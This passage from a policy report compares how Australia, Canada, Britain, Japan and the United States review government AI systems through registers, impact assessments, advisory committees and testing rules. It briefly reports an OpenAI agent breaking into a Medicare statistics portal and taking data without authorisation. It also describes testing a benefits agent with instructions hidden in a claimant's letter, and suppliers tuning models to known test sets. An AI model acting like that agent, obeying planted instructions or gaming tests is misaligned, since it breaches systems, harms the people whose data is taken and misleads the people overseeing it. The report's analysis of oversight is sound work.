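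Publication then sped up, from fewer than one record a month in the first three years to about six a month in the next fifteen months. The government had promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every tool within the standard's scope that departments had identified by March of that year. It kept the promise, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, and the total had reached 125 by April 2026. The standard became mandatory for central government in 2025, but the article mentions no penalties. A list of known tools, a deadline and an irritated parliamentary committee probably explain much of the increase. The promise did not cover tools that departments had not identified, or those used by the public bodies attached to them.

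Australia's federal government required most of its agencies to publish an AI transparency statement by February 2025. Six months later, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, tried to find and read them all. They found no central collection of statements and no public list of the agencies that had to publish one. They searched the web as a member of the public might, then checked each agency's website, and later compared their results with a list from the Digital Transformation Agency. In total they found 110 statements, some of them voluntary.

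The Digital Transformation Agency, which is responsible for the policy, checked compliance against a list of 92 bodies and believed that all of them had complied. One was a preventive health agency that had closed in 2014, and the researchers could find neither a website nor a statement for it. They also identified 30 bodies that might fall under the policy but for which they could find no statement, including the agency that runs disability insurance. Some of the 30 may be exempt, but the list still omitted some bodies that the policy covered.

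Many of the statements that did exist were uninformative. Five did not make clear whether the agency used AI. Fourteen did not address human oversight, and half of those came from agencies that were using AI. In another 19, the agency repeated or paraphrased the official standard, typically stating that the public did not interact with AI, or feel significant effects from it, without human intervention. Weatherall and colleagues point out that this could mean either that the agency has no such systems or that it has them and a member of staff is involved somewhere. They call this "literal compliance" and partly blame the wording of the standard, which combines separate questions. Other agencies were much more informative. IP Australia, which registers patents and trade marks, described a fully automated tool that checks trade marks for the public.

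In the United States, a December 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office found that 20 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but that 15 of the inventories were partly incomplete or inaccurate. The inventories gave outsiders far more information than Australia's general statements because each entry covered a particular use, but a reviewer would still have had to check an entry before relying on it.

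An accurate entry may also leave out what a reviewer most needs. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries in the Canadian register. About a quarter did not specify the system's data. In many entries, departments promised speed or consistency without mentioning errors, and few entries explained how staff learned to interpret the results or notice a failure. The study covers only what departments wrote down, so some may train staff well without mentioning it in the register. But a reviewer would have little information for choosing which systems to examine, because a dangerous tool and a harmless one can both be described as a way to reduce backlogs.

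### Review before launch, after changes and after incidents

Most of these rules apply mainly just before launch. The Canadian tool requires the department to complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of design and again just before launch, because the finished system may differ from the plan. After launch, the department must update its answers on a schedule it chooses and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

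Deciding what counts as a change is difficult. The Canadian guide on scope lists a new group of clients, a new service and an upgrade in analytical ability as significant modifications. It does not count security patches, a move to another server, or retraining that leaves the system's abilities much the same. These examples fit a model that the department controls. If a supplier replaces a hosted model overnight, the department may not know whether the new model's abilities are much the same until it has tested them.

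Suppose the benefits agency launches its AI agent with a caseworker check on every suspension. In March the supplier updates the model, which could alter the error rate for any group of claimants even though the agency has changed nothing. In April the agency lets the AI agent send claimants letters demanding repayment. This doesn't change the error rate, but it makes each error worse because a claimant may now pay back money that was rightly theirs. If the agency treated its original approval as lasting, it would review neither change.

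A single approval is poorly suited to a system that changes every month because the evidence behind the approval quickly goes out of date. A peer review under the Canadian guide may take three months, and by then a supplier with monthly updates will have released three newer versions. The risk also accumulates, so if each update has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one in a year is about 46 per cent. Repeating the full review every month would not work because the reviewer would have to start each one before finishing the last.

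It would be more practical to make the check depend on what changed. The agency could keep a set of past cases with known answers, run every new version on them before switching over, and send the reviewer the error rates for each group. A full review would follow only if a rate rose by more than an agreed margin. The reviewer should keep some cases secret, since a supplier that knows the whole set can tune its model to pass. It should also replace outdated cases as claimants' circumstances change. A new permission, such as the power to send demands or stop payments, should get its own review even if the model is identical.

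Use of an AI tool can spread without any technical change to it. ANU Cybernetics' *Timeline*, an Australian project, logs 436 changes to agencies' transparency statements. The trade agency Austrade first described a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant by a limited number of staff, and later reported that it had made the tool available to everyone. A reviewer that had approved the trial would have examined a much smaller deployment than the one that followed.

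Review after an incident can draw on real evidence, but somebody has to notice the incident first. The Canadian proposals of 2024 would have had departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overruled the system, and then correct the problems. An outside reviewer would also need to hear about these problems. A numerical threshold can trigger a review, for instance when claimants win more than a set share of their appeals against the system's decisions. At the time of Ontario's audit, the ministry in charge had set no responsibilities, guidelines or timelines for tracking projects after their endorsement, so a project could be endorsed without anybody having the job of checking on it later.

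### Defence, intelligence and policing

Many of these rules exempt national security. The Canadian directive does not apply to national security systems, and Australia's transparency policy exempts the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies. The reasons for such exemptions are partly sound. A smuggler could use a published account of how a border system selects parcels to evade it. An intelligence agency may be unable to describe a tool without revealing what it collects, and a commander may have only hours to make a decision that would take a civilian department months.

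These are stronger reasons to keep a review secret or make it fast than to have none, since secrecy also keeps out the journalists, lawyers and complainants who might otherwise find a fault. Exemptions for whole organisations also cover ordinary work. Australia's defence exemption extends to Defence Housing Australia, which houses military families, although it published a statement anyway. Canada's guide takes a narrower view of secrecy, urging departments to meet every requirement they can without harming national security. A department could, for example, test a classified system for bias and withhold only the details that would help an adversary.

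Police forces have shown that some disclosure is possible. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police has completed impact assessments. Britain's search page for *Algorithmic transparency records* lists the Ministry of Defence, the Home Office and West Midlands Police among the organisations it covers. Disclosure may still reveal very little. The Australian Federal Police, for example, wrote that it was exploring ways to "enrich data", which, as Weatherall and colleagues observe, could mean cleaning up a recording or predicting who will offend.

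Where publication is impossible, a government can use reviewers with security clearance. Canada's directive names the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency, as one source of experts for the highest-impact systems. These experts know the technology but may be close to the agencies they review. A specialised watchdog is more independent of those agencies. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security oversees the intelligence agencies, but its transparency statement reports only limited testing of AI within its office. An institute could lend such a watchdog technical staff with security clearance, who would report to it in secret.

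American policy on AI in national security has moved away from detailed safeguards. A 2026 presidential memorandum replaced a Biden administration memorandum whose accompanying framework banned some uses of AI in national security systems and set minimum precautions for others. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the change, says the new memorandum has no comparable framework for protecting rights. The memorandum's stated aims include faster adoption of AI while ensuring its "responsible use", according to FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. Without specific precautions, an internal reviewer has fewer requirements to hold an agency to.

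### What a technical reviewer needs to see

Documents alone cannot reveal every fault to a reviewer, because the people who wrote them may have missed some. Ontario bought a facial recognition service that residents will use to prove their identity online. The supplier's 2022 test report covered 214 people, a group described in the report as "too small". A second report, on attempts to fool the system, covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the ministry had not challenged either report and had no plan for more representative tests. A reviewer with the same papers could have spotted the gap in testing, but would have needed to run new tests to learn whether the service rejected some groups more often.

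Hands-on testing can reveal a lot quickly. When Ontario's procurement agency chose suppliers of software that writes up medical consultations, it played the same two simulated conversations to every product. All 20 approved products made mistakes, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. But the agency gave these results little weight. Accuracy counted for 4 per cent of the score and a presence in Ontario for 30 per cent. There was no minimum score for accuracy, so a supplier could have scored zero on it and still won approval.

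For an agent like the one in the benefits example, the reviewer needs the deployed configuration: the exact model version, the agency's instructions to it, the databases it can read, the actions it can take and the thresholds at which it takes them. The reviewer also needs test accounts, with invented claimants and a caseworker's view of the screen, in a copy of the system that cannot affect real payments. It could then hide an instruction in a claimant's letter to see whether the agent follows it, or compare how the agent handles two claimants who differ only in the pattern of their wages.

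Logs show how real staff work with the system. A useful log records what the agent read, what it proposed, what the caseworker decided and how long the decision took. If caseworkers confirm 990 of every 1,000 suspensions, typically within ten seconds, they are probably not checking the evidence. The logs contain personal data, and removing it can also remove information the reviewer needs. For example, a reviewer can't compare error rates for people with irregular hours if the file no longer shows their hours. Under the Canadian guide on peer review, the department and reviewer should decide together whether de-identified data would be enough.

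Much of this access depends on the supplier. Das and colleagues found that 38 per cent of the systems in the Canadian register came from outside vendors. Under the Canadian directive, a department's contract for proprietary software must give it every released version and preserve the government's right to test the system, or have outsiders test it, for a specific audit, investigation or similar purpose. This suits software the department installs on its own machines, but the supplier of a large hosted model will seldom hand over a copy, and its terms of use may forbid the attacks a safety tester wants to try.

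The agency therefore has to obtain the supplier's consent before it signs, while it can still choose another supplier. The contract should permit adversarial tests by a named reviewer and require the supplier to give notice of each model change and keep the old version available long enough to compare the two. It should also state who keeps the logs and for how long. If the agency leaves these terms out, a reviewer with full authority over the agency may still need the supplier's permission to test the system.

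## Compulsory referral with non-binding advice in Australia and Japan

Australia is introducing a requirement for federal agencies to refer their riskiest new uses of AI to a committee of senior officials, though agencies may proceed whatever the committee advises. The head of Australia's AI safety institute is a member, which gives the institute a regular role in reviewing government deployments. This is unusual for such a body. The state of New South Wales has run a similar committee for longer, and Japan has an advisory board for its ministries' riskier uses of generative AI.

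### An institute without statutory powers

The Australian government announced its AI safety institute on 25 November 2025. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a submission to ministers from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, called the institute a key element of Australia's approach to regulating AI. But in a February 2026 briefing, released under freedom of information, the department told the assistant minister that the institute would not enforce compliance and "has no statutory powers".

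The institute has A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, and A$7.9 million in ongoing funding after that. It is a branch within one of the department's divisions, so its head ranks well below the people who run the agencies it advises. One of its four teams looks for early signs of new risks, another tests advanced AI systems, and a third advises agencies and regulators on good practice.

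The fourth team's work sounds more like supervision. It handles requests from the rest of government and tracks what agencies and regulators do to reduce AI risks, so that no harm is overlooked. The tracking probably covers mostly bodies in charge of a field, such as a consumer regulator dealing with AI-generated scams, but it could also cover an agency's own systems. If an agency ignored a warning about its benefits software, the team could record this and tell the minister, but it could not demand the test results or set a deadline for a repair.

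Australia's AI Safety Institute may be able to offer agencies testing as well as written advice. Its goals include testing "new AI models and applications", which could cover a system that an agency has built around a commercial model. Australian researchers have also contributed to international exercises that tested AI agents for data leaks and fraud. The same methods would be useful for testing a benefits agency's AI agent that reads letters from claimants, if the agency agreed.

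### The route from impact assessment to advice

The AI Review Committee belongs to a different organisation, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which writes the federal policy on AI in government. On 22 June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced the committee's six members, all federal officials. The chair is the DTA's chief executive, Chris Fechner. The others are Kate Conroy, who heads the AI Safety Institute; the Privacy Commissioner; the National Cyber Security Coordinator; and senior officials from the Public Service Commission and the Tax Office.

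A case begins inside the agency, under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025). The second version took effect on 15 December 2025. It applies, with some exceptions, to the 104 "non-corporate" federal bodies, which are legally part of the central government and include the main departments. It does not bind another 74 bodies that are legally separate.

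While designing a system, the agency checks whether the policy covers it. The policy applies if, for example, the system will materially influence decisions about people, could cause more than insignificant harm, or uses personal data. It would normally not cover a grammar checker in office software, but it would clearly cover the benefits agent that suspends payments. The agency would therefore have to finish an impact assessment and apply the agreed safeguards before launch, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*. The agency may use the DTA's assessment tool or its own procedure, as long as that procedure covers everything the tool does and rates risks at least as severely.

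The agency then rates eight kinds of risk, including unfair discrimination, breaches of privacy and loss of public confidence. It judges how likely and how serious each harm would be, and uses a matrix to combine the two into a rating. This rating covers inherent risk, which the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) defines as the risk with only the usual controls in place. The assessing agency rates residual risk separately at the end.

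These ratings leave much to judgement. In the DTA's table, discrimination has "moderate" consequences if it noticeably harms certain people or groups, and "major" consequences if it does serious, tangible harm to individuals and multiple groups. The benefits agency could argue for "moderate" because its agent's high error rate affected only one group, claimants with irregular hours. According to InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*, the high-risk band in the 2024 version of the policy ran from moderate consequences that were almost certain to severe consequences that were unlikely but not rare. On that scale, the agent would be high-risk if the agency called the harm "almost certain", but might not be if it called the same harm "likely".

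A high inherent rating requires more senior people to be involved, but they all work for the agency. The project team must report the system to the official accountable for AI in the agency, explaining the rating and the planned safeguards, and a board or senior executive must oversee it. The team may consult outside experts but does not have to. An earlier pilot version of the tool provided for external review where applicable, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Internal review and next steps*. The December 2025 version ends with the agency's internal review.

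The committee is meant to add an outside check after this point. It advises on new uses whose residual risk is high, and on uses that the agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel. Its members assess whether the proposed safeguards and oversight are appropriate, and the agency then makes the decision. The DTA's announcement did not include a duty to reply to the advice, publish it or explain a refusal to follow it.

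Under the December 2025 policy, agencies had to report a use with high inherent risk to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) once they had decided to deploy it, but they did not have to send anything to the committee, which did not yet exist. The DTA wrote that a similar report under the 2024 policy was "not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case". The DTA's *Appendix A* set out a plan to amend both the policy and the assessment tool so that high-risk cases would go to the committee. The force of the referral rule depends heavily on those amendments, because without them an agency that skipped the committee would have broken no rule in the policy.

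### Cases that stay with the agency

The agency's own duties depend on inherent risk, while referral depends mainly on residual risk, which the agency also rates. If the benefits agency lowers its rating to medium because claimants can appeal, the committee never examines whether appeals are a good enough safeguard. Claimants who have just lost their income may not manage to appeal in time, and the agency has an interest in believing they will.

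The committee will also tend to miss overconfident agencies, which need its advice more than candid ones do. An agency that admits a high residual risk has little reason to launch before adding more safeguards, and one agency has announced that it will not approve any use whose risk stays medium or high after safeguards. The committee's cases will therefore come mostly from agencies that admit a danger and still want to proceed.

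The DTA could narrow this gap with information it should already receive. Besides reporting uses with high inherent risk, agencies must share their registers of AI uses with it every six months, according to APS Academy, the public service's training body. The DTA could compare these records with the committee's cases and list every system that started as high-risk but never reached the committee. It could then check in a sample whether the safeguards justified the lower ratings, though normally only after the decision to deploy.

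For some systems, the law constrains agencies more than the committee does. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies that they generally need express authority in legislation to automate a decision that an Act entrusts to an official. An agency might well need such authority to let an AI agent suspend benefit payments by itself, and a claimant could challenge a suspension made without it. The rule would protect claimants much less if a caseworker formally made the decision.

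### The committee's first months

The committee has held its first meeting. In a speech on 21 July 2026, Lucy Poole, a deputy head of the DTA, called the meeting a sign of progress but said that central bodies can achieve only so much and that the real test is what happens inside agencies (Poole, 2026). The DTA had promised to publish the committee's terms of reference after that meeting and to publish communiqués from later ones. The terms should specify whether the committee can demand evidence, how long an agency must wait for advice, and whether anyone records what the agency did with the advice.

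Under the DTA's timetable, the committee was to review one or two high-risk projects in late 2026 and reach "full maturity" between then and early 2027, when it would review every high-risk case and give written advice. It is therefore too early to judge its influence. One or two trial cases would show little anyway, since the agencies involved are likely to cooperate and know they are being watched. Cases are also only starting to build up, because agencies had until 15 December 2026 to begin assessing new uses under the policy and have until 30 April 2027 to deal with those already running.

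The committee plans to meet every six weeks, or eight or nine times a year. If agencies referred 45 cases in a year, the members would have to handle about five at each meeting, on top of demanding full-time jobs. They would depend on staff to read the assessments and find the weak points. An agency that just missed a meeting could also have to wait six weeks for the next one, and might be tempted to lower its rating instead.

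The government has budgeted far more for adopting AI than for reviewing it. The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing on the programme that created the committee, puts the programme's total funding at A$225.2 million over four years. The DTA gets A$7.7 million of this, about 3 per cent, for the committee and other work on AI governance. A shared AI platform and a chat assistant for public servants get A$166.4 million. Reviewing a system should cost much less than building one, so the ratio alone doesn't prove neglect. But A$7.7 million would not pay for many specialists to test agencies' systems in depth, so the institute's technical staff matter more to the committee than one would expect from the institute's single seat.

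The committee can review a serious incident only after the agency has finished its own response. Suppose the benefits agent wrongly stops thousands of payments in January, and the agency takes until June to repair the system and repay people. The committee could not begin its review until June, too late to shorten the claimants' five-month wait, though it might help other agencies avoid the same fault. By then the agency might also have replaced the faulty version, leaving the reviewers with little evidence besides the agency's own account.

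The committee's original role was somewhat broader. Under *Trust*, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s part of the plan published in November 2025, the committee was to support the response to serious incidents. It might also have studied a whole class of systems, for example after a sudden rise in the use of predictive tools to check compliance. Such a study could find a fault that several agencies shared and had each rated as modest. The DTA did not list these studies among the committee's tasks when it announced the members, though the terms of reference could still allow them.

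### Two state committees

In New South Wales, agencies must submit a system to the state's AI Review Committee when the official assessment framework identifies a high or critical risk. The committee's advice does not bind them, according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*. The legal effect is much the same as in the federal plan, which differs mainly in its membership. Ten of the twelve members in New South Wales come from outside the state administration, including academics, company directors and a corporate privacy officer. The chair, Edward Santow, is a former national Human Rights Commissioner. iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* reported that federal ministers preferred to choose members from within the public service.

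Outsiders can object without worrying about their next posting, and several of the state's members have built or tested AI systems. Federal officials know more about how agencies work. A tax official, for example, may see at once that a planned safeguard would fail in a busy office. Neither group can make an agency follow its advice, but an outsider who felt ignored might be more willing to resign or complain in public, which an agency would want to avoid.

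The state has also changed its referral trigger by replacing long self-assessments with a spreadsheet that sets the risk level automatically, as iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reported. For example, a public chatbot that collects sensitive personal information now counts as high-risk and goes to the committee. An agency can still answer a question wrongly, but unlike a federal agency, it no longer chooses the overall rating. The state's Office for AI expects an assessment to take less than 30 minutes instead of days. That is enough time to sort systems into groups but not to find a fault like the benefits agent's 60 per cent error rate, so the later review has to catch such faults.

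The new trigger mostly does not apply to systems already in use. iTnews understood that agencies would not have to reassess these systems unless their scope, risk or features had changed greatly. A system whose owners underrated its risk a few years ago can therefore keep its old rating.

The New South Wales committee, unlike the federal one, has existed long enough for an auditor to judge it. Its public page describes the members and the duty to refer, but does not list the cases or what agencies did with the advice. The state's experience shows that a government can run compulsory referral alongside non-binding advice, but without that information, it does not show that the advice changes deployments.

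Western Australia has broader criteria for referral. The WA Government sends a project to its AI Advisory Board if the residual risk is mid-range or higher, if the state's Digital Capability Fund pays for it, or if the total cost exceeds A$5 million. An agency that rated its benefits agent "medium" would probably still face review there, and a system costing A$6 million would be reviewed even if its risk was rated low. Broader criteria mean a longer queue, and a federal committee that meets every six weeks might struggle to review all medium-risk uses as well.

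### The OpenAI incident and the planned regulator

On 18 June 2026, four days before the DTA announced the federal committee, an AI agent developed by OpenAI broke into a government website. It took information without authorisation from a public portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The breach affected Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare and welfare payments. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, and later apologised for the breach and its slow response. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor but the incident unacceptable.

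The agent belonged to a company, and Services Australia had neither bought it nor approved its use. Services Australia therefore could not have covered it in an impact assessment, and the AI Review Committee would have had nothing to review beforehand. The incident is evidence about how developers control their agents and how well agencies defend their websites, but not about whether agencies listen to advice on their own AI.

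The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed and tested its procedures for malicious cyberattacks, not for a company's system behaving unexpectedly. Officials across government did not consider the incident's wider implications early on because nobody was sure how novel it was. The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. It also stressed that agencies need to replace old technology and keep fewer systems open to the internet.

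On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. The companies would have to keep their models secure during development and use, manage serious risks, and report incidents quickly. The regulator could penalise companies for breaking these rules or refusing independent checks of their models. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The institute would remain a tester, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

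As announced, these powers do not cover agencies that use AI. A department would gain indirectly, because the government's shared platform offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the new standards would presumably cover both companies. The department might then learn sooner that a model had caused problems elsewhere. But no one would gain the power to make the benefits agency add a caseworker or lower its error rate. If parliament passes the plan in this form, the institute will have more power to examine OpenAI's models than a federal department's own system, because the company would face a penalty for refusing and the department would not.

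Compulsory checks of frontier models could also leave the institute with less time to help the committee. Ministers set the institute's budget of about A$7.5 million a year before they announced the checks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people qualified to do them. Unless the institute grows, it will probably put a deadline for testing a company's model ahead of a request from the committee, because only the test would have legal force.

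### Japan's advisory board

Japan's arrangement resembles the federal Australian one but is limited to generative AI. Under a guideline the Digital Agency issued in May 2025, each ministry appoints a chief AI officer, and the team planning a system checks whether the use is likely to be high-risk. The team considers who will use the system, what kind of work it will do, whether it involves confidential or personal data, and whether an official will judge the output before anyone acts on it. The ministry reports likely high-risk uses to an expert advisory board, which can give advice, but the ministry makes the decision.

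These questions are more about the planned use than the quality of the safeguards, so a ministry may find it harder to argue that a risky system belongs in a lower category. The last question is an exception, because a team can promise human judgement that turns out to be a formality.

The chief AI officer in a Japanese ministry both promotes generative AI and manages its risks. Australia divides these jobs between chief AI officers, who drive adoption, and accountable officials, who remain responsible for governance. Only 42 of 178 federal bodies had reported appointing a chief AI officer by 22 May 2026. A single officer can weigh speed against safety with full knowledge of both, but may be reluctant to refer a project they have championed. When the jobs are split, at least one official has no stake in a quick launch.

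Japan's AI Safety Institute supports this process indirectly. It operates within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and has published guides to evaluating AI systems and to testing them with simulated attacks. Ministries can use these methods when they buy or build an AI system, but the institute cannot approve or block one. Australia's institute has no greater legal power, but it has a member on the committee that reviews individual cases.

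An expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies in Japan customarily treat a ministry's guidance as an order. Ministries may not defer in the same way to the advisory board, which is a panel of experts.

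## Tests that take effect through another body's rules: the United States and Britain

Japanese ministries can use their AI safety institute's testing guides or ignore them. If a body with authority over the ministries ordered them to run those tests and meet a set result, the guides would bind them, although the institute would have gained no power. The United States has handled computer security in roughly this way for more than twenty years, with NIST, which also houses the US centre for AI testing, as the technical agency.

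### How NIST's security standards bind agencies

NIST cannot give orders to other agencies. It drafts security standards and sends them to the Secretary of Commerce, who heads its parent department. Under title 40 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary issues the standards, and those that set minimum security requirements for federal information systems are compulsory. The Secretary has six months to decide on a draft and must let the public comment before rejecting it or changing it significantly. The President may also disapprove or modify a standard, but must do so personally and publish the decision. These rules do not cover national security systems.

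Two short standards set out agencies' main duties. Under the first, from 2004, an agency rates each system as low, moderate or high impact according to the damage that a leak, a corrupted record or an outage would do. The second, from 2006, sets minimum requirements in 17 areas, which agencies must meet with controls from a much longer NIST catalogue, such as access limits, activity logs and backups. NIST can revise the catalogue without a new order from the Secretary. A similar split between a fixed duty to test and revisable tests would suit AI, since a test of a model can go out of date within months.

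Several bodies check whether agencies comply. Inside the agency, assessors examine the controls, and a senior official then accepts the remaining risk and authorises the system. Each year, either the agency's inspector general (an internal watchdog legally protected from interference) or an outside auditor evaluates the whole security programme. The White House budget office oversees agencies and reports to Congress, while the federal cybersecurity agency monitors their systems and can issue its own directives.

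Until 2002, agency heads could waive some compulsory standards. The law Congress passed that year has no waiver provision, though agencies can still adapt individual controls to their circumstances. Even without waivers, the standards have not made federal systems secure. The Government Accountability Office has kept information security on its list of high-risk areas since 1997, mostly because agencies are slow to fix known weaknesses.

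The Secretary of Commerce could probably use the same route to issue a standard for testing AI, at least where the test concerned security. A test for hidden instructions in a claimant's letter would fit easily. A limit on how often a benefits system may wrongly suspend payments would be harder to justify, because it concerns fair treatment more than security. For now, NIST's best-known guidance on AI, its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary.

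### The budget office's rules for high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget sets binding rules on AI for US federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (3 April 2025), replaced a Biden administration memorandum. The new memorandum covers AI that agencies build, buy or already use, except in national security systems. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow its risk rules.

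The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, health or critical infrastructure. A use can qualify whether or not a human oversees the decision, so the benefits agency's use would still be high-impact if a caseworker signed each suspension but relied mainly on the AI agent's output. The budget office also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact. An official who thinks a listed use does not qualify must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who passes the explanation to the budget office only on request.

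An agency must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use. Before launch, it must test the system and complete an impact assessment. Once the system is running, it must monitor the results, train the staff who use them and keep suitable human oversight. It must also give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback from users and the public.

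The duty to test is binding, but the agency designs the test. The budget office requires the test to reflect "expected real-world outcomes" but sets no pass mark. If the supplier will not reveal the model or its data, the agency can send the system questions and study the answers, or give the supplier test cases to run and get back the results. An agency could choose a method from the US centre or an easier one, and the benefits agency might believe in good faith that it only needed to measure an average error rate.

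Someone at the same agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, but that official may sign despite them, so the review is advisory even though the rest of the procedure is compulsory. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the earlier memorandum gave the evaluation to the chief AI officer or an advisory board. Langevin also found that the new rules dropped a specific duty to notify the public in plain language and people's right to opt out of some AI decisions.

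Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the practices. After that, an agency must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. This rule is formally stronger than anything in the Australian or Japanese arrangements, where an agency can carry on after hearing an objection, but the agency itself first decides whether its system complies. The budget office can ask for the evidence during periodic reviews but does not have to clear each system.

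### Waivers, pilots and what agencies have disclosed

The chief AI officer can waive any minimum practice for a particular system if the officer concludes in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground is sensible for a flood warning system, because people might die while the agency waits for a full assessment. The second is much wider, and the benefits agency could use it to argue that having caseworkers confirm suspensions would slow its work against fraud. The official judging that argument would also have a duty to promote AI in the agency.

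The officer cannot delegate the decision to grant a waiver, must renew each waiver every year and must report it to the budget office within 30 days of granting it. The agency also has to publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, or announce that it has no active waivers. But the budget office does not have to approve a waiver and learns of it after it is granted. If the benefits agent suspended 1,000 payments a month at its present error rate, about 280 people could lose their money by mistake before the report was due.

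Pilots are exempt from the practices if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out where possible. For an office chatbot, this exemption is a reasonable way to let an agency learn before spending much money. It protects people less well when the system looks for wrongdoing, because an agency is unlikely to let people suspected of fraud opt out. A pilot of the benefits agent in a region with a tenth of the claimants would suspend about 100 people a month, 28 of them wrongly, and each of those 28 would lose as much as under a national system.

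Most agencies published their compliance plans in September and October 2025, about half a year before the deadline. Langevin compared four of them. The Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C. did not expect to grant any waivers, though the small agency was still working out how its AI governance body would operate. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, did not disclose in their plans whether they had any waivers. Homeland Security, which runs some of the riskiest systems, had its own method for deciding which uses counted as high-risk.

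These were plans, so they are weak evidence of what agencies did when the deadline arrived. A better record would show which systems an agency stopped, repaired or exempted after April 2026. The required waiver summaries and yearly inventories should supply part of that record, but they may be incomplete. Langevin cites 2023 research that could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the actions required under the main federal AI policies of the time. The same research found that nearly half of agencies had failed to publish an inventory despite using machine learning.

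In December 2025, the budget office added rules about the models themselves. Its Memorandum M-26-04, which followed a presidential order against "woke" AI in government, directs agencies to write requirements for truthfulness and ideological neutrality into their contracts for large language models. The White House can evidently make a desired property of a model a condition of sale within a few months, but it has not yet made a safety test from the US centre such a condition.

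### The US centre's agreement on USAi

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 as a shared platform on which federal agencies can try out and use AI models from several companies. Staff can use a chatbot, or an agency can connect the models to its own software. According to GSA's *AI strategies and compliance plan* (2025), agencies can also run standard sets of tests on the platform, compare models and export the results for an audit. GSA and the US centre were already preparing joint tests for bias and resistance to attack.

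In March 2026, CAISI signed a formal agreement with GSA to help it and its partner agencies develop methods for evaluating performance, security and functionality in "real-world user workflows" (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, 2026). This is closer to government deployment than most of CAISI's work, because a test in a workflow could measure, for example, how often a model misreads a payslip in a claimant's file.

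The agreement is to produce guidelines for assessing systems before launch and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. GSA also expects help with hands-on testing and with choosing and interpreting benchmarks, which are standardised tests for comparing models. Other agencies will get guidelines and checklists that they "can use", but the agreement as announced does not require them to.

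They also did not announce a pass mark or give the centre a say over which models the platform offers. GSA runs the platform and could presumably decline a model with poor results, but it has not promised to. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that GSA did not answer a reporter's questions about how it currently evaluates models, what scoring it would use and whether it would publish the assessments. On the public evidence, a poor result informs GSA's choice but does not by itself keep a model off USAi.

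GSA was also drafting a contract clause that would let the government test suppliers' systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and unsolicited ideological content. The clause would solve part of the access problem, since suppliers could no longer refuse the tests, but it would leave open what happens to a model that fails. The government showed that it can exclude a supplier everywhere at once when it banned Anthropic after a clash with the Pentagon. But as FedScoop describes it, that dispute was apparently about what the government may use the technology for, not a test result.

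If GSA did make a safety test a condition of entry, the effect could be large, because a model that failed would be unavailable to every agency on the platform. Agencies could still buy the model directly through the bulk deals GSA negotiates, unless the condition covered those deals too. Within its own offices, GSA also reviews how staff use a model. A senior board approves high-impact uses, and before launch staff must submit an impact statement, a plan for independent evaluation and real-world test results. The board governs only GSA, so the Department of Labor, for example, is responsible for what it builds on USAi.

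Some of the centre's newest tests have little bearing on such uses. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous applications, which it developed with the centre. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) quotes the company's head of policy, Max Fenkell, as saying that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This finding might well justify keeping a model out of a public chatbot at a chemical safety agency, but it is close to irrelevant for the benefits office.

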